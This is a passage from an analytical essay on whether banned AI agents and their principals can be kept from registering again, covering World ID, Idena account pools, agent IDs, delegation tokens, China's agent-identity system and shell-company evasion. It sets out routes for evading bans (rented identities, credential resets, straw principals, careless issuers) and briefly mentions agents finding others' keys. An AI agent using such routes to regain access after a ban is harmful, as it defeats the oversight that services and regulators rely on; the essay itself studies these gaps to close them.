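Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, combined these ideas in a proposal. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and either makes it expire or regularly checks that the original holder still has it. The holder uses a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link those pseudonyms through the credential, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. Governments, companies or other bodies could be issuers. The proposal relies on two limits that Adler and colleagues believed AI systems had, which are that they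 could not pass as a human in person or break strong cryptography.

One of the main purposes of proof of personhood is to stop banned users from returning. A service could limit each credential to one account, or to a few, as long as it can count the accounts linked to each credential. It could also let people vouch for their agents without giving their names. If an agent caused harm and the person who vouched for it did nothing about it, the service could suspend that person, who then could not vouch for another agent there for a time.

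According to the proposal, this should work even if vouching is voluntary, because owners of well-behaved agents would want to vouch for them, and an agent nobody vouched for would begin to look suspicious. That depends on most honest owners having a credential. As long as few people have one, a missing credential is weak evidence against an agent.

Adler and colleagues say a personhood credential doesn't prevent deception, because a person can verify an account and then hand it to an AI. They expect "authentication farms", where people do this for money, if services don't limit how often each credential can be used. Someone harmed by an agent would also have trouble suing its principal, because the credential alone doesn't identify anyone. Suspension may be the only penalty available, and it means little to a person who never wanted to use the service.

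### World ID and AgentKit in 2026

Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, led the development of World ID. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, by the company's own count. That is about three times the 6 million announced in July 2024, but only around 0.2% of the world's population. About 1.1 million of those sign-ups were in North America.

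A code host that required a World ID would turn away nearly all of its potential customers, so it would probably make verification optional and offer a badge or extra features to people who verify. A banned agent could then register without verifying, and the cap would protect only the features reserved for verified people.

A service also has to choose the right kind of check. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* lists three levels of assurance, from lowest to highest: a selfie, an official document, and "Human". Worldcoin's developer guide, *Add World ID to your app*, recommends the Orb when a service needs each user to be a unique person. The selfie option shows only that someone is in front of the camera, so a service that accepted it would lose most of the protection against re-registration.

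The guide tells services to store each nullifier and reject duplicates, mainly so that nobody can vote or claim a reward twice. The same record can enforce a ban if the service keeps it after closing the account. If the service deletes it along with the offender's other data, the offender can register again.

World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, also supports sessions that continue across a person's devices. World warns in its code documentation that the nullifiers used for these sessions don't guarantee that a user is unique. A service that checked only the session couldn't reliably recognise a banned person who opened a new session, so it would still need a separate proof of uniqueness at registration.

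AgentKit, which World launched in March 2026, lets a verified person delegate proof of personhood to AI agents. Its limits apply to each person, not each agent. In an example from Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, someone running 100 agents still gets only three free uses of a service in total. In DefiLlama's interview *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer says that payment alone can't ensure fair access, because agents that can pay could buy up scarce goods such as tickets.

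World demonstrated this by offering 500 hats that agents could order for their owners, one per verified human. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit* reports that buyers in four countries claimed all 500 and that creating extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for more. This is encouraging evidence about fairness among customers who each want a hat, but it doesn't test what a banned operator would do to get back in. Few people would bother recruiting others to get another free hat.

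A service could turn such a limit into a ban by cutting a person's allowance to zero. All of that person's agents would then lose access to the service, and registering a new agent wouldn't restore it. The person would keep access to other services.

Delegation also creates keys that can be stolen, because a user connects an agent by generating a key and giving it to the agent. If another agent found one of Ana's keys, as OpenAI's agents found other people's keys at Hugging Face, it might appear to have her backing, and the service could ban her for what it did.

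A company can also get around a ban by having another employee register the agent, because a personhood system counts people rather than companies. If Ana's shop has 12 employees and the code host bans her nullifier, any of the other 11 can register the same agent for the shop. A registry that knows the legal identity behind an agent could connect those attempts, which is the subject of the next section.

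### When a lost credential becomes a new identity

People lose phones, so issuers need a way to replace a credential. If the replacement has a new secret, it produces new nullifiers, and services that banned the old ones won't recognise the person.

According to Worldcoin's *World ID Reset*, a World ID 2.0 user whose ID had been lost or stolen could verify again at an Orb, which cancelled the old ID and issued a new one. The user would then appear new to services. The system allowed one reset every 14 days, or about 26 a year.

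With periodic resets, a ban only delays an agent's return. If resets happen every 14 days, an agent that lasts two hours before each ban is active for two hours in every 336, or 0.6% of the time. That is too little to make spamming worthwhile, but an agent that steals money gets a new opportunity every fortnight. An agent that usually avoids detection for more than two weeks would lose hardly any access.

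Worldcoin advised services to ask users to verify again periodically, for example every 30 days. Someone who reset a World ID might then have two verified accounts for a while, but could renew only one. This works well against a person who wants many accounts at once, but it doesn't stop someone whose old account is banned, because that person needs only one.

Periodic checks can make bans expire. If each month's check counts as a new action, everyone gets a new nullifier each month, and the code host can't match April's nullifiers with the ones it banned in March. IPTF, a privacy group connected with the blockchain Ethereum, describes a similar design that allows each user one session a day. Because the nullifier is calculated partly from the date, a ban on it would last only until midnight. To make bans last, a service needs an additional nullifier whose inputs never change.

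For a ban to last, the person's side of the calculation must also stay the same after a phone is lost. In the IPTF design, the nullifier depends on an identifier in the credential, not on a secret stored on the phone. The phone disguises this identifier and sends it to a group of servers, which apply their own secret key without seeing the identifier. The phone then removes the disguise to get the nullifier. If a replacement credential carries the same identifier, the old ban still applies, though changing the servers' key can change the nullifier.

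Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* describes World ID's change from credentials tied to one device to accounts that people can recover and use on several devices. If a recovered account keeps its nullifiers, someone can no longer get around a ban by losing a phone. They would still escape the ban if they could abandon the account and enrol again.

Preserving the link reduces privacy. An issuer that keeps no record of which credential belongs to whom can't tell which one to cancel when a person reports a loss. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a lost credential soon stops working anyway. The renewed credential would have to produce the same nullifiers, or the holder's bans would end whenever a credential expired.

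Having several issuers creates a simpler gap. If the code host accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare their records, Ana can register three times. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. In their view, three accounts per person are much less dangerous than 100. A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different populations, such as two states that enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used the card with another issuer.

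### What happened on Idena

An operator can use other people's credentials even if every person has exactly one. The most detailed evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that aimed to give each human one account, one vote and an equal share of rewards.

Idena verified people through simultaneous online ceremonies. Every one to three weeks, all participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles by choosing which order of images told a sensible story. Few people could do this for two accounts at once, and hardly anyone could for three. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots succeeded in creating fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. During that period, the system admitted real and mostly unique humans, though current AI models would probably find such puzzles much easier.

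Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts. It locked 20% of each participant's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status. Anyone who knew the account's secret key could make the withdrawal, so a buyer had reason to fear that the seller would take the money after the sale and leave the account worthless.

Operators responded by paying people in local currency to attend the ceremonies, while controlling the accounts themselves. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to do this. Some operators gave participants modified software that hid the secret keys from them. Idena put warnings for participants in the puzzle pages, but few of them left their operators.

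In March 2021 Idena began to let accounts join openly declared pools, partly to see how large the problem was. Joining a pool also made accounts cheaper to run, because the operator no longer needed separate software for each. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts rose from 22% to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All of them showed signs that someone other than the participants held the keys, such as many accounts making the same transaction at the same moment. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same operator, so 23 separate entities ran the 31 pools. By May 2022, these 23 controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and the three largest controlled about 19%.

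The study can't establish how many participants understood the arrangement. Some may have willingly paid an operator to handle the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most did not, partly because a real market in such services would have produced public complaints and advertisements, and there were almost none. A banned agent could get a working identity from either a willing or a deceived participant.

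Idena peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. If the three largest operators had 19% of them, each controlled about 1,000 on average and could replace a banned identity about 1,000 times. If each identity gave two hours of access before it was banned, an operator would have about 2,000 hours, or 83 days, of continuous access. If a service accepted three issuers and each person enrolled with all of them, this would rise to 250 days.

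The rewards also suggest a price. A verified account earned a median of $14 between ceremonies, so an operator seeking a profit would usually have paid the participant less than that. An agent earning $20 an hour would recover $14 in 42 minutes. By comparison, the lowest-paid of the three American lenders in the North Korean case received $3,450.

Borrowing proof of personhood should be cheaper than borrowing a legal identity, because the lender takes less risk. An anonymous credential doesn't reveal her name, and the system's privacy protects both her and the borrower. Nullifiers also differ between services, so she can let an agent use her credential to register at the code host and still use it herself everywhere else. A ban at the code host wouldn't affect her if she never planned to use it.

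The problem may be smaller in other systems than in Idena, which paid people for having accounts. That gave operators a reason to collect accounts before anyone wanted to evade a ban. A code host wouldn't pay its members, but a banned operator could still buy accounts with its own money, and Ohlhaver and colleagues say that trade in accounts is a problem in several other personhood protocols. World ID has also given people regular grants of its cryptocurrency, which creates a similar incentive to collect enrolments.

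Frequent checks that the original holder is still present would make renting an identity more expensive, since the operator would have to keep paying. But Idena already required a check every one to three weeks, and operators there made attending these ceremonies part of the job for the people they paid.

### Exclusion, biometrics and coercion

A personhood requirement can shut out people who have done nothing wrong. According to estimates Adler and colleagues cite, 850 million people have no official documents, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may have trouble getting or keeping a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that services can accept several kinds of proof, and that an issuer using biometrics could serve people whom governments have never registered. They also suggest requiring credentials only for additional features. This last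 option protects honest users best, but leaves the basic service open to banned agents.

Biometrics raise a more permanent worry, because nobody can replace a leaked iris. Several governments have investigated or restricted World's collection of biometric data, though some later lifted their restrictions. World says it stores a code instead of the image unless the user chooses otherwise, and that this code doesn't reveal the secret that controls the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that under the older reset rules, someone who had a victim's iris data and could fool an Orb might still reset the victim's World ID and take over her place in the system. Biometrics are optional in the wider proposal, but an issuer that avoids them has to depend on documents, acquaintances or gatherings.

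Coercion is the hardest of these problems to solve with cryptography, since a proof made under threat looks the same as any other. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that systems built on identity are vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion, and that rights to take part online should instead belong to every real person, whatever happens to their identity. One Idena operator in Egypt shared a picture of children taking part in the ceremonies. Ohlhaver and colleagues couldn't tell whether the children were paid at all or thought they were playing a game. If an operator used such a child's credential for an agent that was later banned, the ban would apply to the child, perhaps for life.

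Letting people have a second identity would make such mistakes less damaging, because someone who lost one identity to a thief or a wrongful ban could still return. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who thinks that getting two identities should be much harder than getting one, but that making it impossible could be harmful. Security would weaken only slightly for a service facing one banned person, whose agent would gain two more hours in the running example, but an operator with 1,000 recruits would gain 2,000 hours.

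## Does binding agents to vetted principals stop them from registering again?

A registry could require the legal identity of Ana's shop instead of proof that one of its employees is human. The shop would then be a vetted principal, meaning that an issuer has checked its legal identity before registering any agent to it. A ban would apply to the shop and all its agents, no matter which employee fills in the form.

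A ban on a principal works only if it carries over to the principal's next agent and the principal can't easily become a different legal person. Recent designs for agent identity mostly address the first condition. In older systems for software publishers and trucking companies, offenders have come back as new companies.

### What an agent's ID would contain

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an ID containing a unique identifier and attributes such as who runs the system, how it did in safety tests and which incidents it has caused. They compared it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident records.

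An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. Banning an instance is almost useless against re-registration, since the user can get another by opening a new session.

The proposal also allows incident records that cover more than one instance. If the code host can see every incident associated with a user, it will see the last agent's incidents when the shop registers a new one. If the record covers only the instance, the new agent will appear to have no history. A record for the whole system would count against every other customer who uses the same model. IDs could also link an instance to any instances it creates, so that a banned agent couldn't pass its work to a helper with no history.

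Other parties don't have to see the principal's name. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "identity binding" to mean checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Licence plates work similarly, because anyone can read the plate but the registry knows who owns the car. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them when an agent causes harm, as internet providers do with customers' names in criminal investigations.

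Neither paper proposes making IDs compulsory everywhere. The 2024 paper recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and recommends keeping services open to systems without IDs. A payment service could limit how fast such systems act. Open access lets people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, use these services. It also gives a banned agent a slower way in, with the same strengths and weaknesses as probation.

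### Proving that an agent acts for someone

An ID describes an agent, but a service also needs evidence that the named principal sent it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to provide this evidence that builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one site with an account from another. Suppose Ana wants her agent to update the shop's website by Friday. Her identity provider signs a token that identifies her, and the agent has a token that describes it. Ana then issues a delegation token that names them both and limits the agent to that website until Friday.

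The code host checks all three tokens. If it bans Ana's identity instead of the agent's, she can't get around the ban with a new agent, because its delegation token still links to her.

If Ana's own token comes from a free email account, she can get around the ban by opening another account and delegating from there. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* has a similar gap. In its design, agents generate their own identifiers without a registrar, and the paper assumes that attackers can register as many as they like at negligible cost. Each agent has to show a time-limited delegation from a human, but that human can sign in through ordinary OAuth or with another self-generated identifier, and neither shows that someone has checked who the human is.

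### What standards bodies and payment networks have adopted

In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines that bear on agent identity, and found that none covers an agent's whole life from registration to removal. The most mature, SPIFFE, gives running programs short-lived credentials and is ready for production use. It identifies the program calling a service, but not what that program has been authorised to do. OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. The US standards institute, NIST, had published a concept paper without guidance on implementation, and the European Union had designed its digital identity wallet for citizens.

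Companies also sell products that verify agents, but these use incompatible credentials and rely on different authorities. A ban recorded in one product may therefore have no effect at a service that uses another.

Payment networks have an advantage here, because banks have already checked the people and companies that hold cards. In October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which a shopping agent signs its requests and the merchant checks the signature against keys that Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents before they can make payments. If a network removes an agent, every participating merchant can refuse it. But these programmes mainly approve the companies that offer shopping agents. One such company may have millions of users, and it is still responsible for keeping out any single user who has been banned.

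In July 2026 China released seven national standards for connecting agents, which cover identity codes and identity management. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at the launch event. Estonia has announced plans for agent ID codes, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*.

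### How China's system separates the person from the agent

China's national agent-identity layer, described by He and colleagues, is separate from those codes. It aims to link every registered agent to a verified person or company without telling any business who that is. It divides the information needed for this among government bodies, so that none can make the link alone.

If Ana registered as an individual in China, she would first open an app run by the State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to the country's economic planning agency. The app would send her to the Ministry of Public Security's identity service for a check that includes her face. The ministry would then confirm to SIC that she is real and give it a reference number, but not her name. SIC would receive the same number every time Ana verified herself, while any other organisation would receive a different one.

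Ana would next install SIC's connector software alongside her agent. The agent creates a pair of keys, and SIC registers the public one and issues a credential to certify that the agent has a verified principal. Each time the agent calls a service that requires this credential, it presents a fresh proof, which the service checks and records.

| Who | What they know | Whom they can block |
|---|---|---|
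| A service, such as the code host | The agent's identifier, and that someone verified stands behind it | That one agent |
| SIC | Ana's reference number and all the agents linked to it | All of Ana's agents |
| Ministry of Public Security | Ana's name and reference number, but not her agents | Not part of agent blocking |
| China's internet address registry (CNNIC) | The agent's address and public key | Not part of agent blocking |

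To find out who is behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel SIC to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to say whose it is, and only that authority sees both answers.

The fixed reference number could stop a banned person from registering again. If SIC blocks Ana's number and she verifies herself a second time, the ministry returns the same number. Getting a new phone, agent or pair of keys doesn't change the number, so she can't escape the block as people could under World ID's old reset rules.

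A service has no such power. If the code host bans her agent, Ana can link a new one to her existing registration without another identity check. The new agent gets a new identifier, and the code host can't tell that it has the same principal. As He and colleagues acknowledge, platforms cannot ban a principal or see repeat offences. Services could share a list of banned agents, because an agent's identifier is the same everywhere, but Ana would stop using the agents on that list.

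This isn't an unavoidable price of privacy, since a nullifier would let the code host refuse Ana's next agent without learning her name.

### Who can ask for a block

SIC blocks a principal only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. SIC is technically able to block a principal on its own, but its procedures don't allow this. A code host that repeatedly encounters the same offender would therefore have to persuade a government agency to make the request.

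He and colleagues say that four matters remain unsettled:

- which agencies may request a block
- whether a block only prevents new registrations or also revokes existing credentials
- how a blocked principal can appeal
- whether anyone will publish figures on how often blocks happen

The scope of a block matters most for re-registration. To keep Ana out, a block must both revoke her existing credentials and prevent new registrations. With only the first, she could link another agent the next day, and with only the second, any spare agents she had already linked would keep working.

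Blocking all of a person's agents together also reduces that person's privacy. SIC can do this because every agent Ana registers is linked to the same number, which also lets SIC see them as one profile. He and colleagues mention a design that gives each agent a different number, which would prevent this profiling but make it harder to revoke everything one person had registered.

If an agent starts helper agents that use the same connector, they share its keys, and their signatures are indistinguishable. A service therefore can't block one misbehaving helper without refusing the whole group.

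Registration is voluntary under current law, so a revoked agent can keep working with any service that doesn't require the credential. A blocked principal can also get around the block by having a straw principal register the agent on their behalf.

### Has the system launched?

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the public launch was scheduled for the third quarter of that year. There seems to have been no announcement of a launch by early December, and no operating figures have appeared. The claims about how well it works therefore rest on its design and internal testing.

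They also have a stake in it. The lead author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the venture that operates it, and the others work for institutions involved in the system. They disclose this and say they intend to report how much misuse they see and how often authorities trace an agent. They warn that zero traces could mean either that the system deters offenders or that few people use it.

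China has other agent-identity projects. In October 2026 CNNIC, which also runs the address registry in He and colleagues' system, launched a platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that the platform ties an agent's identity to the internet's domain-name system, uses certificates from two authorities and records registrations in a log that nobody can secretly alter. CAICT, a state research institute, has opened its own agent-identity network to outside users, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

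Eleven Chinese government bodies have also issued rules, effective 1 March 2027, for a digital identity system based on a national blockchain. IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》* (2026) reports that the police ministry will verify individuals and the authority that manages national company codes will verify companies. Registration is voluntary, and the rules encourage using the system to identify agents. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet specify how to authenticate agents, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

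Even in China, then, an agent may soon be able to register in several systems. Blocking a principal in one system will keep it out of the others only if they recognise the block.

### Software publishers that came back as new companies

For companies, the system by He and colleagues checks the national register of organisations instead of a face. This confirms that a company exists, but the people who control a banned company may be able to form another, as software publishers have already done.

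Windows uses code-signing certificates to tell users who published a program. A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity before issuing a certificate, which the publisher then uses to sign its programs. Criminals want these certificates because signed malware looks more trustworthy and is more likely to get past SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns about unfamiliar programs.

In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues investigated four leading black-market sellers of code-signing certificates and looked for the certificates in a collection of recent signed malware. Malware authors had previously relied on stealing publishers' keys or applying for certificates themselves, but by 2017 buying from these sellers had become more important than either method. Legitimate authorities had issued the certificates, often to shell companies, which exist on paper but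 do no real business.

An authority that discovered the abuse could revoke the certificate, but revocation affected only one company. The seller could set up another, and registering a company online in Britain cost £12 in 2018. An agent that earns $20 an hour would earn that back in under an hour. The certificate costs more than the company, but a check that only confirms that a company exists does very little to stop someone from creating a new principal.

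Since June 2023, the industry has required publishers to keep their signing keys in secure hardware. This makes the keys harder to steal but doesn't stop an authority from issuing a certificate to a shell company. A British law is more relevant to re-registration. Since November 2025, it has required new company directors to verify their identity, so an issuer could check whether a banned director is behind a new company. The issuer would still miss an offender who pays someone else to be the director.

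### Trucking companies that changed their names

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) registers American truck and bus companies that work across state lines, and it can order unsafe ones off the road. Some owners responded by registering again as a new company with a clean safety record, known in the industry as a chameleon carrier. In August 2008, a bus crash near Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. The bus operator was a continuation of a company the FMCSA had already ordered to stop, and the agency began comparing some new applications with its records of older companies.

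The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this vetting in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) and found that the FMCSA vetted only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants in 2010. The auditors searched the records of all new applicants, including freight companies, for details that matched those of an older company with a reason to escape its record. They found 759 matching applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010.

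A match didn't prove evasion, since a company can take over another's address or staff for honest reasons. But 18% of the matching applicants went on to have a severe crash, three times the 6% rate among other new applicants, so even this rough comparison of records identified a higher-risk group. The agency had vetted almost none of the matching applicants.

Later rules made a new name less useful to a banned company. Since 2012 the FMCSA has been able to shut down a company it finds to be a continuation of a banned one, and to merge their safety records. Officials can consider whether the companies share owners, managers, vehicles or premises. A 2014 rule also lets the agency act against companies whose managers have a pattern of serious violations. The auditors' figures end before these rules, so we can't tell from them how many returns the rules have prevented.

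An agent registry could also treat a new company as the old one if enough of the business is the same, but it would have less evidence. A trucking company that changes its name usually still needs trucks, drivers and somewhere to park, and replacing them all is expensive. An operator can move an agent to another rented computer in minutes. The registry would therefore have to rely more on directors, bank accounts, customers and the agent's task, which are also used to link accounts on ordinary services.

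### The weakest issuer

A banned principal can apply to the most careless issuer that services still accept. Any system with several issuers has this problem, even if most of them are very thorough.

Suppose the code host accepts credentials from ten issuers, and each has a 5% chance of failing to recognise a banned principal. If their mistakes are independent, a banned principal that applies to all ten has a 40% chance of getting a credential from at least one. If one of the ten misses half of banned principals, the chance rises to 68%. Dropping that issuer would lower it to 37%, while keeping it and making the other nine perfect would lower it only to 50%.

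Offenders also have more reason than others to seek out a careless issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. It often didn't make the checks it claimed to, and there is evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Sites that couldn't have earned a stricter certificate had the most to gain from an easy one. If a careless issuer of agent credentials attracted banned principals in the same way, its credential could become a sign that the holder is less trustworthy.

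A service that noticed this could stop accepting the issuer's credentials, but it would also lose the issuer's honest customers. If the careless issuer's credentials are quick and cheap to get, many of Ana's competitors may have one. If one code host refuses them all, it loses business to hosts that still accept them.

Services have more influence if they act together. Browser makers have this kind of influence over website certificates. In 2018, Google's Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system after Google found that the company had repeatedly failed to follow the rules for issuing them. Website owners had to replace those certificates because Chrome had too many users to ignore.

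Whether anyone can do this for agents depends on where they operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish platforms where several organisations agree on common rules from open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with common rules can keep a list of accepted issuers and remove one that performs badly. On the open internet, each service decides which issuers to accept, so a banned principal can register again with services that accept bad ones.

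The problem also exists between countries. A credential from one national system doesn't automatically count in another, so a code host with customers around the world would probably accept dozens of national issuers. Someone banned by one issuer might get a credential from another through a second nationality or a foreign company. Accepting only the issuers with the strictest checks would prevent many such returns, but it would also exclude honest customers from every other country.

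### Sharing ban lists

Issuers could close some of these gaps by telling one another whom they have banned. This is fairly simple for companies, which usually have public registration numbers. A list of those numbers would reveal little that isn't already public, apart from the bans. But the list would miss new shell companies unless it also named the people who control them.

Individuals are harder to list without giving up privacy. China's ministry gives each organisation a different reference number for the same person so that organisations can't compare their records. A shared list would need a common identifier, such as a passport number, and whoever held the list could also use that identifier to track people across services. Issuers could use cryptography to learn only whether an applicant is on the list, but then a rejected applicant would need some way to find out who had put her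 there.

A shared list also makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose a million principals each use the same 50 services, and each service wrongly bans one principal in 10,000 every year. That makes about 5,000 wrongful bans a year, each of which cuts a principal off from one service. If all 50 services enforce one another's bans, each mistake cuts a principal off from all of them. A business that could have survived losing its code host might not survive also losing its bank, mail provider and cloud company.

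Services could reduce this damage by treating an entry on the list as a reason to look more closely, rather than refusing automatically. They could also limit the list to serious, well-documented offences such as fraud or breaking into computers, and let entries expire. Each entry should name the service that made it and give the reason, so that it can be appealed.

### Making issuers pay for careless checks

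A law or contract could make an issuer liable for some of the harm done by agents it should have refused. This would give the issuer a reason to check properly even if services can't tell a careful issuer from a careless one.

The penalty for issuers that admit banned principals may have to be large. Suppose 1% of applicants are banned principals. A thorough check costs $40 and stops 90% of them, while a quick check costs $5 and stops 50%. The quick check saves the issuer $35 per applicant but lets in one extra banned principal for every 250 applicants. Liability therefore makes the thorough check worthwhile only if each extra banned principal costs the issuer more than $8,750. If victims prove their case one time in four, the harm from each has to exceed $35,000.

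Holding issuers liable might work for agents that handle company bank accounts, but it would do little about agents that post spam. Liability would also give issuers a reason to turn away applicants who are merely hard to check, such as new businesses, refugees and people with foreign documents. A cap on damages would reduce this problem, but it would weaken issuers' incentive to vet carefully where the possible harm is greatest.

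The law does not yet offer much basis for holding issuers liable. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. An issuer could still accept liability by contract. Careful issuers might do this to attract services, but careless ones would have no reason to.

### Who controls the power to revoke

A single registry that could block any principal would solve the weakest-issuer problem, because a refused applicant could not turn to another issuer. But whoever controlled the registry could also shut people out of much of the economy.

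Suppose Ana runs a news site that criticises local officials, and her agents publish its articles, answer its readers and pay its contributors. Blocking her reference number would stop all of this at once. The services involved would see that her credentials had stopped working, but they couldn't tell whether she had committed fraud or annoyed somebody powerful.

He and colleagues recognise the danger and call their system's revocation power a "pseudonymous kill switch". They also set out the harshest reading of their design, in which the state can see the whole agent economy and privacy protects people only from businesses. Only procedure, not a technical barrier, restrains the power to trace people. The person traced receives no notice within a legal proceeding, and nobody can combine the two agencies' logs to audit a trace from start to finish.

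They reply that registration is voluntary, that businesses never learn who is behind an agent, and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. These are real protections against companies and against a leak at one agency, but they offer much less against a government that controls both agencies. Registration also becomes less voluntary as more services require it, because an agent without a credential would have fewer places to work.

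He and colleagues propose an independent oversight body, regular public statistics, and legal powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. They intend these safeguards mainly for tracing but say that revocation needs the same scrutiny. All three would depend on courts and regulators willing to overrule the government.

A technical alternative is to divide the power to trace among several bodies, so that a trace is mathematically impossible unless enough of them participate. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. The state would probably still appoint the bodies, and they would all have to manage their keys reliably for years. A registry could protect revocation the same way, but waiting for several bodies to respond would be a serious drawback when an agent can make thousands of calls a minute.

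One compromise would let a single body suspend a principal immediately, but only for a short period such as 72 hours. The suspension would end automatically unless an independent court or panel confirmed it. A wrongly suspended shop would lose up to three days of business, which is serious but recoverable, and a dangerous agent would lose its access at once. The rules would also have to bar repeated suspensions for the same reason, or an official could keep renewing them.

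International use makes any central power harder to rely on. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the standards of the country receiving it. They expect the agent economy to split between these two groups of countries. The same argument applies to revocation. If a European code host learned that a foreign government had blocked Ana's agents, it would have to decide whether she was a criminal or a critic of that government. Trusting the block might help to silence her, but a policy of ignoring such blocks could let agents banned for good reason keep operating there.
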